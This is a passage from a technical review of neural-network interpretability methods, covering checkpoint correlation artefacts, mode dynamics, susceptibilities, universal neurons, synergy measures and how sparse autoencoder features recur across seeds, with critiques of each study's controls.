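Checkpoints are not independent observations. With 100 independent rows, the correlation between two unrelated columns has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the columns are instead random walks, where each value is the previous value plus an independent random step, the standard deviation is about 0.49, and saving more checkpoints does not reduce it.

Drift makes this worse by adding a trend to each weight's path. Suppose two weights each drift steadily while also taking independent random steps, and each weight's total drift is five times the distance its random steps alone would typically carry it. The absolute correlation between their paths will be about 0.9. Correlation mode decomposition ignores the sign, so it could group these weights whether they drift in the same direction or in opposite directions.

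In an extreme case, weight decay shrinks all the unused embedding rows in the Pythia models by the same factor at each step. Their weights therefore have absolute correlations of 1 with each other across checkpoints, apart from rounding, and would form a perfect mode that has no function.

Principal component analysis is just as easily misled. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what it finds in a random walk that has many more dimensions than steps. In so many dimensions, independent steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the result depends only on the way the walk adds them up. After n steps, the k-th largest eigenvalue is about n²/(π²k²), and its share of the variance is

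ρₖ = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component accounts for 60.8% of the variance, the second for 15.2% and the third for 6.8%. The first share is 6/π², which is the component's variance, n²/π², divided by the total variance after subtracting the walk's mean, about n²/6. One intermediate equation in Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's paper instead divides by n²/2, the total before subtracting the mean, which would give 20%. Their final formula is still correct because they require the shares to add up to 1, and it closely matched their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

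The components also look meaningful, even though every step was random. Along the first component, the walk follows half a cosine wave, moving smoothly from one extreme to the other as if making steady progress. Along the second, it follows a full wave, going out and coming back. Plotting the two against each other gives a curve like a parabola.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared a random walk with the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, recording the network's weights at 1,500 consecutive steps at the start, middle and end of training. The variance was distributed across principal components much as in a random walk, except that the first component's share was even larger. They describe this as a random walk with a large drift. When a walk has a constant drift, the first component points in the direction of the drift and the others behave as they would without it.

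Given this resemblance, we should expect a dominant first component and smooth curves even if no groups of weights learn together, though the resemblance doesn't mean that training is random.

Their analysis also suggests that the largest principal components may matter little to the network's performance. Suppose random steps push the weights around a bowl-shaped minimum of the loss (the error that training reduces) while the gradient pulls them back. The pull is weakest in the directions where the loss curves least, so the weights move furthest along them. After enough steps, these directions dominate the principal components, even if there are relatively few of them.

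### Separating drift from function

The usual null model shuffles each column separately, which is far too lenient a test for checkpoints. Shuffling removes the smoothness of each path as well as any coupling between paths, so even independent random walks would appear strongly coupled compared with the shuffled data.

It helps to correlate the changes in weights between checkpoints instead of the weights themselves. The changes in independent random walks are uncorrelated apart from ordinary sampling error, and a constant drift adds the same amount to each change, so subtracting the mean removes it. However, if the learning rate falls tenfold during training, the updates to all drifting weights shrink together and still correlate.

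A stricter control compares weights from different runs. We could train several networks with the same schedule and data order but different initial weights, then correlate each weight's path in one network with the paths of weights in the same layer of another. These weights cannot have influenced each other, so any correlation between them must come from smoothness, drift, or something the runs share, such as the schedule. Correlations within a single run would have to exceed this level to suggest coupling specific to that network.

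But this control could hide a real mechanism that develops at the same time in every run. To separate common drift from common function, we need networks that drift similarly but have no real function to learn, which we can get by scrambling the targets while keeping the initial weights, inputs and schedule the same. Groups that appear with both real and scrambled targets probably reflect training in general. Groups that appear only with real targets could reflect a function, though we would still need an intervention to establish this. The main experiments with correlation mode decomposition include neither control.

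### Mode Dynamics

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, analyses the changes between checkpoints and measures how much they affect the network's output. If θₜ is the list of all weights at checkpoint t, each update is a sum of fixed directions uₖ with changing amplitudes:

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = Σ aₖ,ₜ uₖ

The directions, again called modes, come from a singular value decomposition. This is much like principal component analysis but doesn't subtract the mean update, so a steady drift can still be a leading mode. Each weight can belong to many modes. Mode k contributes approximately aₖ,ₜJₜuₖ to the change in output, where Jₜ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at checkpoint t.

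Honarvar ranks the modes by adding up each mode's contributions over several checkpoints and squaring the size of the total. Dividing this square by the sum of the squares for all modes gives the mode's share, ρₖ. The participation ratio, 1/Σρₖ², indicates how many modes matter. It is 2 if two modes have equal shares, and about 1.2 if their shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

In the induction task, a transformer must find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. After "A B C D A", the answer is B. Honarvar trained five one-layer transformers on this task, varying only their initial weights, and saved 1,000 updates from each. The participation ratio averaged 1.99, and between two and five modes accounted for 90% of the total in every run. The top five modes reproduced at least 94.9% of the variance in the combined contribution of all the modes.

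These networks saw only 30 training sequences, and Honarvar measured the modes on the same sequences, so the networks may have memorised the answers. A larger set of experiments suggests that having few modes is weak evidence of what a network has learned. Honarvar trained 225 small transformers on each of three tasks and measured the participation ratio of a single update halfway through training. The ratio averaged 3.8 for copying a token, 11.0 for induction and 13.0 for memorising random labels. The random-label task is close to the scrambled-target control, and its average is not very different from the one for induction.

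The modes also depend on how often one saves the weights. In five further induction runs, Honarvar kept only some of the checkpoints and repeated the analysis:

| Steps between checkpoints | Modes needed for 90% | Overlap of the top five modes with those at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.53 |

An overlap of 1 means the two sets of modes span the same directions. Each training run in the earlier five-run experiment moved in only about 50 independent directions, and two random sets of five among 50 directions would overlap by about 0.1. The observed overlaps are well above that, but the modes clearly are not fixed properties of a network. Comparisons of modes across seeds should use the same checkpoint schedule for every run.

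An intervention gives better evidence that the modes matter. Honarvar trained networks on 864 induction sequences, found their leading modes, and restarted each network from the same initial weights. During the second run, the training procedure removed the part of every gradient that lay along the chosen modes, so the weights could not move in those directions. Accuracy on 216 unseen sequences after 7,000 steps, averaged over five seeds, was as follows:

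| Directions removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes with the largest effect on the output | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar amounts of movement but less effect on the output | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Leading modes with their entries scrambled within each weight matrix or vector | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Accuracy was 95.7% with no modes removed. Picking at random from the three possible answers in the sequence would give 33%, so removing even one leading mode nearly prevented learning in the time available. The scrambled modes had the same size in each weight matrix or vector, so it evidently mattered which weights moved together.

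It is less surprising that the first row is worse than the second, because Honarvar chose the leading modes for their effect on the output. The test also used each network's own modes, found after a complete training run, so it shows that each network depended on those directions when learning from that starting point, but not that different networks depended on corresponding directions.

The amount of movement along a mode can be a poor guide to its importance. Honarvar also analysed 51 public checkpoints of Pythia-70M and tried to reconstruct how the model's scores for each possible next token changed. On unseen text, the five modes with the largest effect on the output accounted for 73% of the change, while the five with the most movement accounted for 13%.

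Even a very accurate reconstruction of a model's scores can fail to reproduce its predictions. Twenty modes accounted for 97% of the change in Pythia-70M's scores, but the reconstruction's highest-scoring token never matched the trained model's in the 128 test passages. The 97% is an average over all 50,304 scores, while the prediction depends only on which score is highest.

Honarvar states that the study did not test whether the same modes recur across runs or become active in the same order. Each mode is a direction in a network's weight space, and corresponding units can be numbered differently in different networks, so comparing modes directly would require aligning the units. Comparing how the modes change the outputs for the same inputs might avoid this, since the outputs have the same meaning in every network.

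### Susceptibilities

Another approach is to vary a network's weights around their trained values and see which parts of the network affect which predictions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) does this with susceptibilities, a measure adapted from statistical physics.

They start from a trained network and take many small gradient steps with added noise, which gives a sample of nearby weight settings. Settings with a lower loss are more likely to be sampled. For a component C, such as an attention head, and a token y that follows the text x, the susceptibility is

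χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here L is the average loss over all the data, and ℓ_xy is the loss on this one token. φ_C is the increase in average loss when only the weights in C change. If changes to the head that raise the average loss raise the loss on this token even more, the covariance is positive and χ is negative. Wang and colleagues interpret a negative χ as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, which they call expression. They interpret a positive χ as a sign that the head works against predicting the token, which they call suppression.

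Each susceptibility is a covariance over sampled weight settings. Wang and colleagues arrange the susceptibilities in a table with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. They then look for heads that respond to the same tokens in a coordinated way, much as biologists group genes whose activity rises and falls together.

The model is a transformer with three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. The table has 260,000 rows, drawn from 13 kinds of text such as code, legal opinions and emails. Wang and colleagues rescale the columns and analyse them with principal components and UMAP, a method that places similar rows close together on a map. They repeat this at several checkpoints to see how the map develops.

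At the end of training, the first component accounts for 95% of the variance, and all the heads have the same sign in it. It ranges from tokens that most heads express to tokens that most heads suppress. Some of this global factor may come from defining each entry as a covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. One of those averages, the token's average excess loss over all the sampled settings, is the same for every head, so it could make all the columns vary together.

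The second component accounts for only 2.6% of the variance but is easier to connect to a known mechanism. Within each layer, its coefficients are highest on the heads in the induction circuit, which performs the kind of prediction described above. In an idealised version, one head records which token came before each position, and a head in the next layer uses this to find what followed an earlier copy of the current token. Among tokens that complete a repeated pair, this component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Earlier studies of the same model found that the induction circuit forms around that time.

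The map also has an unexpected structure, which Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. It contains spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many came before. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, but they have no explanation of how. The fin does not appear in a plot of the first three principal components. UMAP can create false clusters, but the fin was present across a wide range of settings.

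### Comparing four seeds

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more networks with different initial weights and data order. The maps for all four networks look very similar. In each map, the same kinds of tokens are at the same ends, repeated pairs separate from word endings, and a spacing fin appears. The average susceptibilities for each kind of token also follow similar curves during training.

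However, the heads that make up the induction circuit differ between seeds. Each head is identified by its layer and number:

| Seed | Attends to the previous token | Attends to the current token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so we should expect the head numbers to differ between seeds. The different counts are more interesting because they mean the heads in the four circuits can't all be matched one to one. The spacing fin also develops differently. In seeds 1 and 2, a group of spacing tokens separates from the rest of the map during training, but not in seeds 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues did not study the other seeds closely enough to explain why.

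The similarity between the maps is a visual judgement. Because the networks all processed the same kinds of text, some of the arrangement could reflect properties of the tokens, such as how predictable they are, that would affect any language model. The inputs alone cannot explain everything, because the kinds of tokens were barely separated at step 900. A more direct comparison would use the same tokens for every seed, remove the global factor, and measure how well the remaining susceptibilities of one network's heads predict those of another's. Nobody has identified the circuit for the spacing fin, so even a close match there would not show whether the four networks count spaces in the same way.

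## Neurons that match or act jointly across training runs

Researchers can also compare neurons in different networks by running all the networks on the same inputs. Each input is then one observation, but the number of networks, usually between two and twenty, still limits any claim about training runs in general.

### Matching neurons one to one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made an early attempt to match individual neurons between independently trained networks. They trained four versions of AlexNet, an image classifier, on ImageNet from different initial weights. All four reached about 59% accuracy.

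Li and colleagues correlated every unit in a layer of one AlexNet network with every unit in the same layer of another. In the first five layers, each unit applies the same filter at every position in an image, so each position in each image counts as one observation. They then matched each unit with its best partner, first letting several units share a partner and then requiring one-to-one pairs.

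In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and responded to nearly identical patterns, while the worst had correlations of about 0.3. Good matches were much rarer in deeper layers:

| Layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Choosing the best of many candidates inflates similarity, but this can't explain the decline, because the fourth layer has four times as many candidates as the first and still has the worst matches. It is harder to judge how impressive the first layer's matches are. Two unrelated filters can correlate just because both respond to brightness, and Li and colleagues report no baseline from untrained or randomly rotated networks.

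A one-to-one pairing can also understate how similar two networks are. Suppose one network uses six filters to represent faces and the other uses five. Only five of the six can be paired with another face filter, so the procedure pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated one.

Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, in case correlation had missed nonlinear relationships. They sorted each unit's activations into bins that each held 5% of the values, with an extra bin for values near zero, and estimated the joint distributions from 60,000 samples. Seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same. This is a weak test, because those pairs have correlations near 1 and almost any measure would rank them highly. Mutual information would be most useful for units with no good linear match, but for those they only looked at a few of the worst pairs.

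Neither measure reflects how strongly a unit responds, which can differ a lot between networks. In the second layer, a unit that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 122 in one network, while similar units in two other networks averaged about 27.

### Matching one neuron to several

A unit may lack a good match because the other network never learned what it represents, or because the other network spreads the same information over several units. For example, if a unit's activation is an equal mix of four uncorrelated units in the other network, those four together predict it perfectly, but its correlation with each is only 0.5.

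To test for this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of all the units in the other. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero, so each prediction used only a few units.

| Layer | Prediction error without the penalty | With a moderate penalty | With the strongest penalty | Units used per prediction at the moderate penalty |
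|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.235 | 0.517 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 | 2.5 |

The strongest penalty probably prevents almost any prediction, so an error of about 0.5 is a reasonable estimate of the error without any information from the other network. Compared with that baseline, a handful of units predict a first-layer unit fairly well. Prediction is weaker in the second layer, where even the unpenalised map removes only about a quarter of the error.

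The maps for the third to fifth layers performed poorly, and Li and colleagues say they do not fully understand why. In the fourth layer, a light penalty lowered the error from 0.478 to 0.423, although the same weights were available without the penalty. Training probably failed to find the best maps, so these results provide little evidence about whether the deeper layers correspond.

Li and colleagues also looked for groups of units in one network that correspond to groups in the other. They put the units from both networks into one correlation matrix, kept the correlations above a threshold, and applied spectral clustering. This method uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the correlations to place strongly linked units close together, then divides the units into a chosen number of clusters.

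One cluster contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. Other clusters contained edge detectors for the same angle. Some clusters had units from only one network, which fits the idea that networks learn some features inconsistently.

This is some evidence that the same groups form under different seeds, but the detailed results come from a single pair of networks and have no null model. The clustering also formed the groups using correlations between the networks, so it can't independently confirm that both networks group their units in the same way. It would be better to cluster each network separately and then check whether matched units fall in matching clusters.

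### Universal neurons in GPT-2

A universal neuron is one whose activations correlate highly with those of some neuron in each of several other networks, given the same inputs. Gurnee and colleagues searched for universal neurons in five GPT-2 Medium models, each with 98,304 neurons. For every neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four.

They compared these correlations with a baseline that mixes the neurons of each layer into random directions. Multiplying a layer's activations by a random Gaussian matrix approximately rotates them, which keeps the layer's information but removes anything special about individual neurons. The excess correlation of a neuron is

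excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random direction)

For example, if a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and the best random directions average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this value was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge has no principled basis.

Only 1,253 neurons qualified, or 1.27% (the paper gives 1.23%). The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Averaging could let a neuron qualify without a match in one of the models, but this was probably uncommon. Among universal neurons, the best match in the most similar model was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one.

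The rotation is a good control for the effect of picking the best match from many candidates. It doesn't measure how much agreement the text and architecture would produce without training, which could be tested with an untrained network. But random initial weights seem unlikely to single out the same word in two networks, so the lack of this test is less serious here than for image filters.

Gurnee and colleagues then sorted the universal neurons into families using several hundred automated tests. Each test measured how much of a neuron's variance could be explained by a simple label, such as whether a token contains a digit.

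| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | Mostly early, as a kind of unigram neuron |
| Previous token | A property of the preceding token, such as a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's position in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
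| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Canada | No clear location |

Alphabet neurons covered 18 of the 26 letters. Many universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same network, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text. A neuron could therefore match any of several near-duplicates, which makes one-to-one matching ambiguous here too.

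Universal neurons respond to the same inputs in different networks. Gurnee and colleagues examined these neurons' outgoing weights to find out what effect they have when active. In later layers, almost all the universal neurons raised or lowered the scores of a related set of tokens, such as year numbers. Neurons that raise scores became more common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that lower scores were the majority near the end. This pattern was very similar in all five GPT-2 Medium models, but it is a pattern across whole layers and does not match individual neurons between models.

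Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on a few neurons. Raising the activation of one neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model made its predictions less certain but left the ranking of the correct token mostly unchanged. They found a similar neuron in one GPT-2 Small model. They did not repeat the intervention on matched neurons across seeds, so they showed that matched neurons respond similarly to inputs, but not that they share a mechanism.

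### Universal neurons during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. They measured activations on five million tokens at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the full run). They used the same excess correlation but compared the reference model with each of the others separately, so a neuron could count as universal if it had a match in just one other model.

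| Training steps | Neurons with an excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early in training. At the 0.5 threshold, the share of neurons that were universal at the first checkpoint was already 83% of the share at the last. But the first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show whether these neurons appeared suddenly or gradually before then.

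More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, compared with the roughly 5% we would expect if the label were assigned at random each time. Persistence was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early-middle ones. Some persistence is expected, because a neuron at 300,000 steps is the same neuron as at 200,000 steps with somewhat different weights. To know whether universal neurons are unusually stable, we would need to know how much other neurons' activations changed over the same period.

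The threshold also affects the persistence figure. At 100,000 steps, 58% of the universal neurons had an excess correlation between 0.5 and 0.6, so a small drop could move many of them below the threshold. Some neurons that stopped counting as universal may have hardly changed.

### Ablating universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of all the universal neurons to zero. They measured the change in the model's loss and the KL divergence, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities differ from the original ones. The predictions changed substantially, whereas removing all the non-universal neurons changed them minimally.

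GPT-2 Small has 36,864 of these neurons, so the second result would mean that the model can do almost as well without about 35,000 of them. That would be remarkable, so the result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on the comparison.

The main comparison did not match the two sets of neurons for layer or activity. When Nandan and colleagues repeated it one layer at a time, removing the universal neurons still did more damage, especially in the first layer, so differences between layers are unlikely to explain the result. Gurnee and colleagues found single-word neurons mostly in the first two layers, so the ablation may partly erase information about which words are in the input.

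Even the comparison within layers did not match the neurons for activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights and to be usually inactive, with occasional strong responses. Removing a neuron would do more damage if its weights were large but less if it were usually inactive, so the direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict.

A better control would match each universal neuron with a non-universal one in the same layer whose output has a similar average size, then remove equal numbers of each. Replacing activations with their averages, as well as with zero, would also help. If a neuron always contributes about the same amount, later layers may depend on that constant, and setting it to zero could disrupt them even if the neuron's variation is unimportant.

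These ablations test whether universal neurons matter within each model. To test whether matched neurons share a mechanism, we would also want to remove a neuron from one network and its match from another, then check whether the same predictions get worse in both.

### Synergistic groups in digit classifiers

Matching neurons by correlation can miss information that only a combination of neurons carries. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia, 2022) searched for such combinations with O-information, a measure that is negative when synergy dominates.

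They trained 20 networks on MNIST from different seeds, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. An observation is one of the 10,000 test images, and the variables are a group of neurons in one layer together with the image's label. To find the most synergistic groups in a layer, they proceeded as follows:

1. Compute the O-information of every group of six neurons with the label. A layer of 20 neurons has 38,760 such groups.
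2. Keep the group with the lowest value.
3. Try adding each remaining neuron, and keep the addition that gives the lowest value.
4. Repeat until the group includes the whole layer.

Clauw and colleagues found redundant groups the same way, by looking for the highest value. Averaged over the 20 networks, redundancy was stronger in the first layer and synergy in the last. They suggest that early neurons detect general features that many digits share, such as edges, while later ones specialise in particular digits.

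The estimates come from a Gaussian copula method, which converts each variable to a Gaussian one while preserving the order of its values, then applies the Gaussian entropy formula. This method misses XOR-like synergy. It also requires variables with a natural order, and the paper does not explain how it handles digit labels, which are only names for classes.

Clauw and colleagues tested the synergistic groups by resetting the network to its initial weights and retraining only the synergistic neurons, keeping the others frozen. They argue that removing neurons from a trained network instead would give the remaining ones inputs unlike any they saw in training, making a drop in accuracy hard to interpret. Accuracy fell less when they retrained the synergistic neurons than when they retrained neurons chosen at random or neurons that individually had the most mutual information with the label.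 Choosing neurons by their individual mutual information worked about as well as choosing them at random.

This suggests that choosing neurons as a group works better than ranking them individually, but synergy may not be the reason. Neurons with high individual scores often carry the same information, so a set of them can be redundant. A fairer comparison would choose the group that jointly carries the most information about the label, whether or not that information is synergistic.

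The 20 networks share a statistic, the balance of synergy and redundancy in each layer, but Clauw and colleagues did not check whether the same group of neurons recurs across networks. One could match the neurons of two networks by their responses to the test images and count how many of the six most synergistic neurons correspond. By chance, two groups of six in a layer of 20 would share 1.8 neurons on average, and would share five or more only about 0.2% of the time.

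### Synergy in networks that learn several tasks

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, used partial information decomposition. This splits the information that several sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. They mostly used pairs of neurons as the sources and the whole next layer as the target. For neurons X₁ and X₂ and target Y, their main definitions are

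redundancy = min[I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)]

synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − max[I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)]

They averaged these values over pairs and divided them by the total mutual information. Some simple cases with fair bits show how the definitions behave:

| Relation between the neurons and the target | I(X₁; Y) | I(X₂; Y) | I(X₁, X₂; Y) | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons and the target carry the same bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
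| The target is the XOR of two independent neurons | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The target records two independent neurons separately | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, each neuron provides a separate bit, so intuitively all the information is unique, but the definitions count one bit as redundant and one as synergistic. Proca and colleagues checked some of their experiments with a second set of definitions, but those give the same values for this row.

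Their first experiments used small networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. Some learned to copy one of two input bits, and others to compute the XOR of the two. For each setting, they trained ten networks from different seeds, then removed neurons in order of their average synergy with the rest of the layer.

Removing the most synergistic neurons first reduced performance more than removing the least synergistic ones first, especially in the XOR networks. Inactive neurons could explain part of this difference. A neuron that never activates carries no information, so its synergy with every other neuron is zero. Such neurons would be among the first removed when starting with the least synergistic, and removing them wouldn't reduce performance. Comparing neurons that carry similar total information about the next layer would be more informative.

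Other networks learned pairs of decision-making tasks. These networks were recurrent, so they carried information from one time step to the next. In each task, the network receives two stimuli and must indicate which is stronger. The stimuli can arrive through either of two sets of inputs, called modalities, and some tasks require the network to ignore one modality. Proca and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that rely on the same modality with pairs that rely on different ones.

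When training alternated between the two tasks, networks trained on different-modality pairs had more synergy than those trained on same-modality pairs. They also had more synergy than networks that learned the same two tasks one after the other and partly forgot the first. Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy helps networks combine different sources of information flexibly.

However, the last row of the table suggests another explanation. Suppose one neuron follows the first modality, another follows the second, and the target reflects both. Under these definitions, up to half of the information then counts as synergy, even though neither neuron combines the modalities. If both neurons follow the same modality, they are redundant and the synergy is low. The result could therefore come from neurons that specialise in different modalities, which is almost the opposite of the proposed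 explanation.

The difference in synergy recurred across seeds, based on ten networks in each setting and statistical tests between the settings. As with O-information, this shows only that a statistic recurs, not that the same group of neurons does. Averaging over pairs also hides which neurons interact.

### Groups behind particular digits

Kerby and colleagues came closer to linking a group of neurons to a function. Their method, Local CorEx, runs CorEx separately on each cluster of similar inputs. They applied it to a classifier trained on MNIST, dividing the test images into 20 clusters.

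They focused on a cluster of images, mostly of fours and nines. Each image was an observation, and the columns were the neurons of one hidden layer and the network's ten output scores. Including the output scores shows which digits each hidden factor is related to.

The first factor in the first hidden layer was related to the score for the digit four. Kerby and colleagues deleted the 50 neurons (a quarter of the layer) that had the most mutual information with this factor. Accuracy fell noticeably in the three clusters that contained many fours and nines but hardly changed in most others. Deleting 80 neurons (40%) from the second hidden layer had a similar effect.

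They did not compare this with deleting the same number of random neurons. Fours and nines look alike, so damage to any part of the network might affect them first. A second analysis started from a cluster of mostly eights. Deleting the group of 50 first-layer neurons for the first factor almost exclusively affected two clusters of mostly eights, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. But deleting the group for the second factor again affected the clusters of fours and nines, along with the eights, so fours and nines may still be unusually easy to disrupt.

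The deletion results come from one classifier, so they can't show whether the same group of neurons recurs under another seed. This would be fairly easy to test, because CorEx gives each image a value for every factor, and these values can be compared between networks that process the same images, even if their neurons do not correspond one to one. One could find the factors separately in two classifiers, correlate their values across the images, and check whether deleting the neurons behind matching factors affects the same digits.

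Kerby and colleagues did train several networks to study dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. They trained ten pairs of classifiers with two hidden layers and ten pairs with three. The networks in each pair had the same initial weights, but only one used dropout. For images from the cluster of fours and nines, the first five factors accounted for the following average amounts of total correlation:

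| Network and layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, first | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Two hidden layers, second | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| Three hidden layers, first | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| Three hidden layers, second | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Three hidden layers, third | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Dropout roughly doubled the total correlation in the later layers but slightly reduced it in the first. Proca and colleagues also found that dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers of their small networks. The task was the same with and without dropout, so a difference in training alone can make two populations differ greatly in how strongly their neurons vary together.

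## Features that recur across models

A network can represent more properties than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers study features instead of neurons, and find them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is also a trained network with its own random seed, so before asking whether two language models share a feature, we need to know whether two autoencoders trained on the same language model would both find it.

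### Training a sparse autoencoder

The training data are a language model's activations at one layer, with one vector x for each token. The language model itself stays fixed. The autoencoder has to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common version called TopK:

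f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds the results to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close as possible to x. For Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 entries, Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 features with k set to 64, 128 or 256.

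An older version sets negative scores to zero instead of using a fixed k. It also adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the remaining scores, which pushes most of them to zero too. The two versions differ considerably in how well their features repeat.

Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct their inputs almost equally well yet learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly as good. But in one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million.

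Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under several conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features as the data grow. One condition is that only one set of features achieves the lowest possible error. If several sets achieve it, more data will not determine which one training finds.

### Matching features

If two dictionaries come from the same layer of the same model, we can compare their decoder directions. Studies often count a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other dictionary is at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, since in 512 dimensions the best match among 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.17. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, no pair reached 0.7.

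A one-to-one matching needs a threshold like this because it gives every feature a partner, even if the two are dissimilar. Ghosh and colleagues point out that matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights can select the same partner for a feature even when neither similarity is high.

Researchers compare features from different models by correlating their activations over the same tokens, as they do for neurons. They cannot compare the features' directions directly, because the models' activation spaces have different axes.

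### Repeating the training with new seeds

According to Lim and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than the older kind did. The shared fraction fell as k increased and rose with longer training.

Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-70M. They trained three autoencoders for each value of k on a billion tokens, with the data in the same order each time, which probably makes the features easier to match. A feature counted as stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries:

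| Features active per token | Features active often enough to assess | Stable features, as a share of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

With k at 256, most features were hardly ever active, but even among those that were, only about 16% were stable.

A feature without a match may still belong to something that repeats. Suppose one dictionary has three features along perpendicular directions, and another describes the same three-dimensional space with these directions:

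(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

These are also perpendicular and have length 1. The highest similarity between features from different dictionaries is 2/3, so none of them counts as shared, even though both dictionaries cover exactly the same space. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that many unstable features are similar to this example, in that they cluster in small subspaces that do recur across seeds. These features also contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions.

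This suggests that the subspace is sometimes a better unit of comparison than the feature. It also suggests that some apparent matches between features may be false, since when a subspace recurs, a second dictionary might contain a direction within 45° of a given feature without containing the same feature.

Lim and colleagues tested whether matched features were the same feature by comparing their activations. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 for the two smaller values of k. For a feature and its second-best match, the median was 0.03 or less. Most matched pairs therefore appear to be the same feature.

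### Predicting which features recur

Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict feature stability from a single one. They used six statistics, including how often a feature is active and how crowded its surroundings are, measured by the feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

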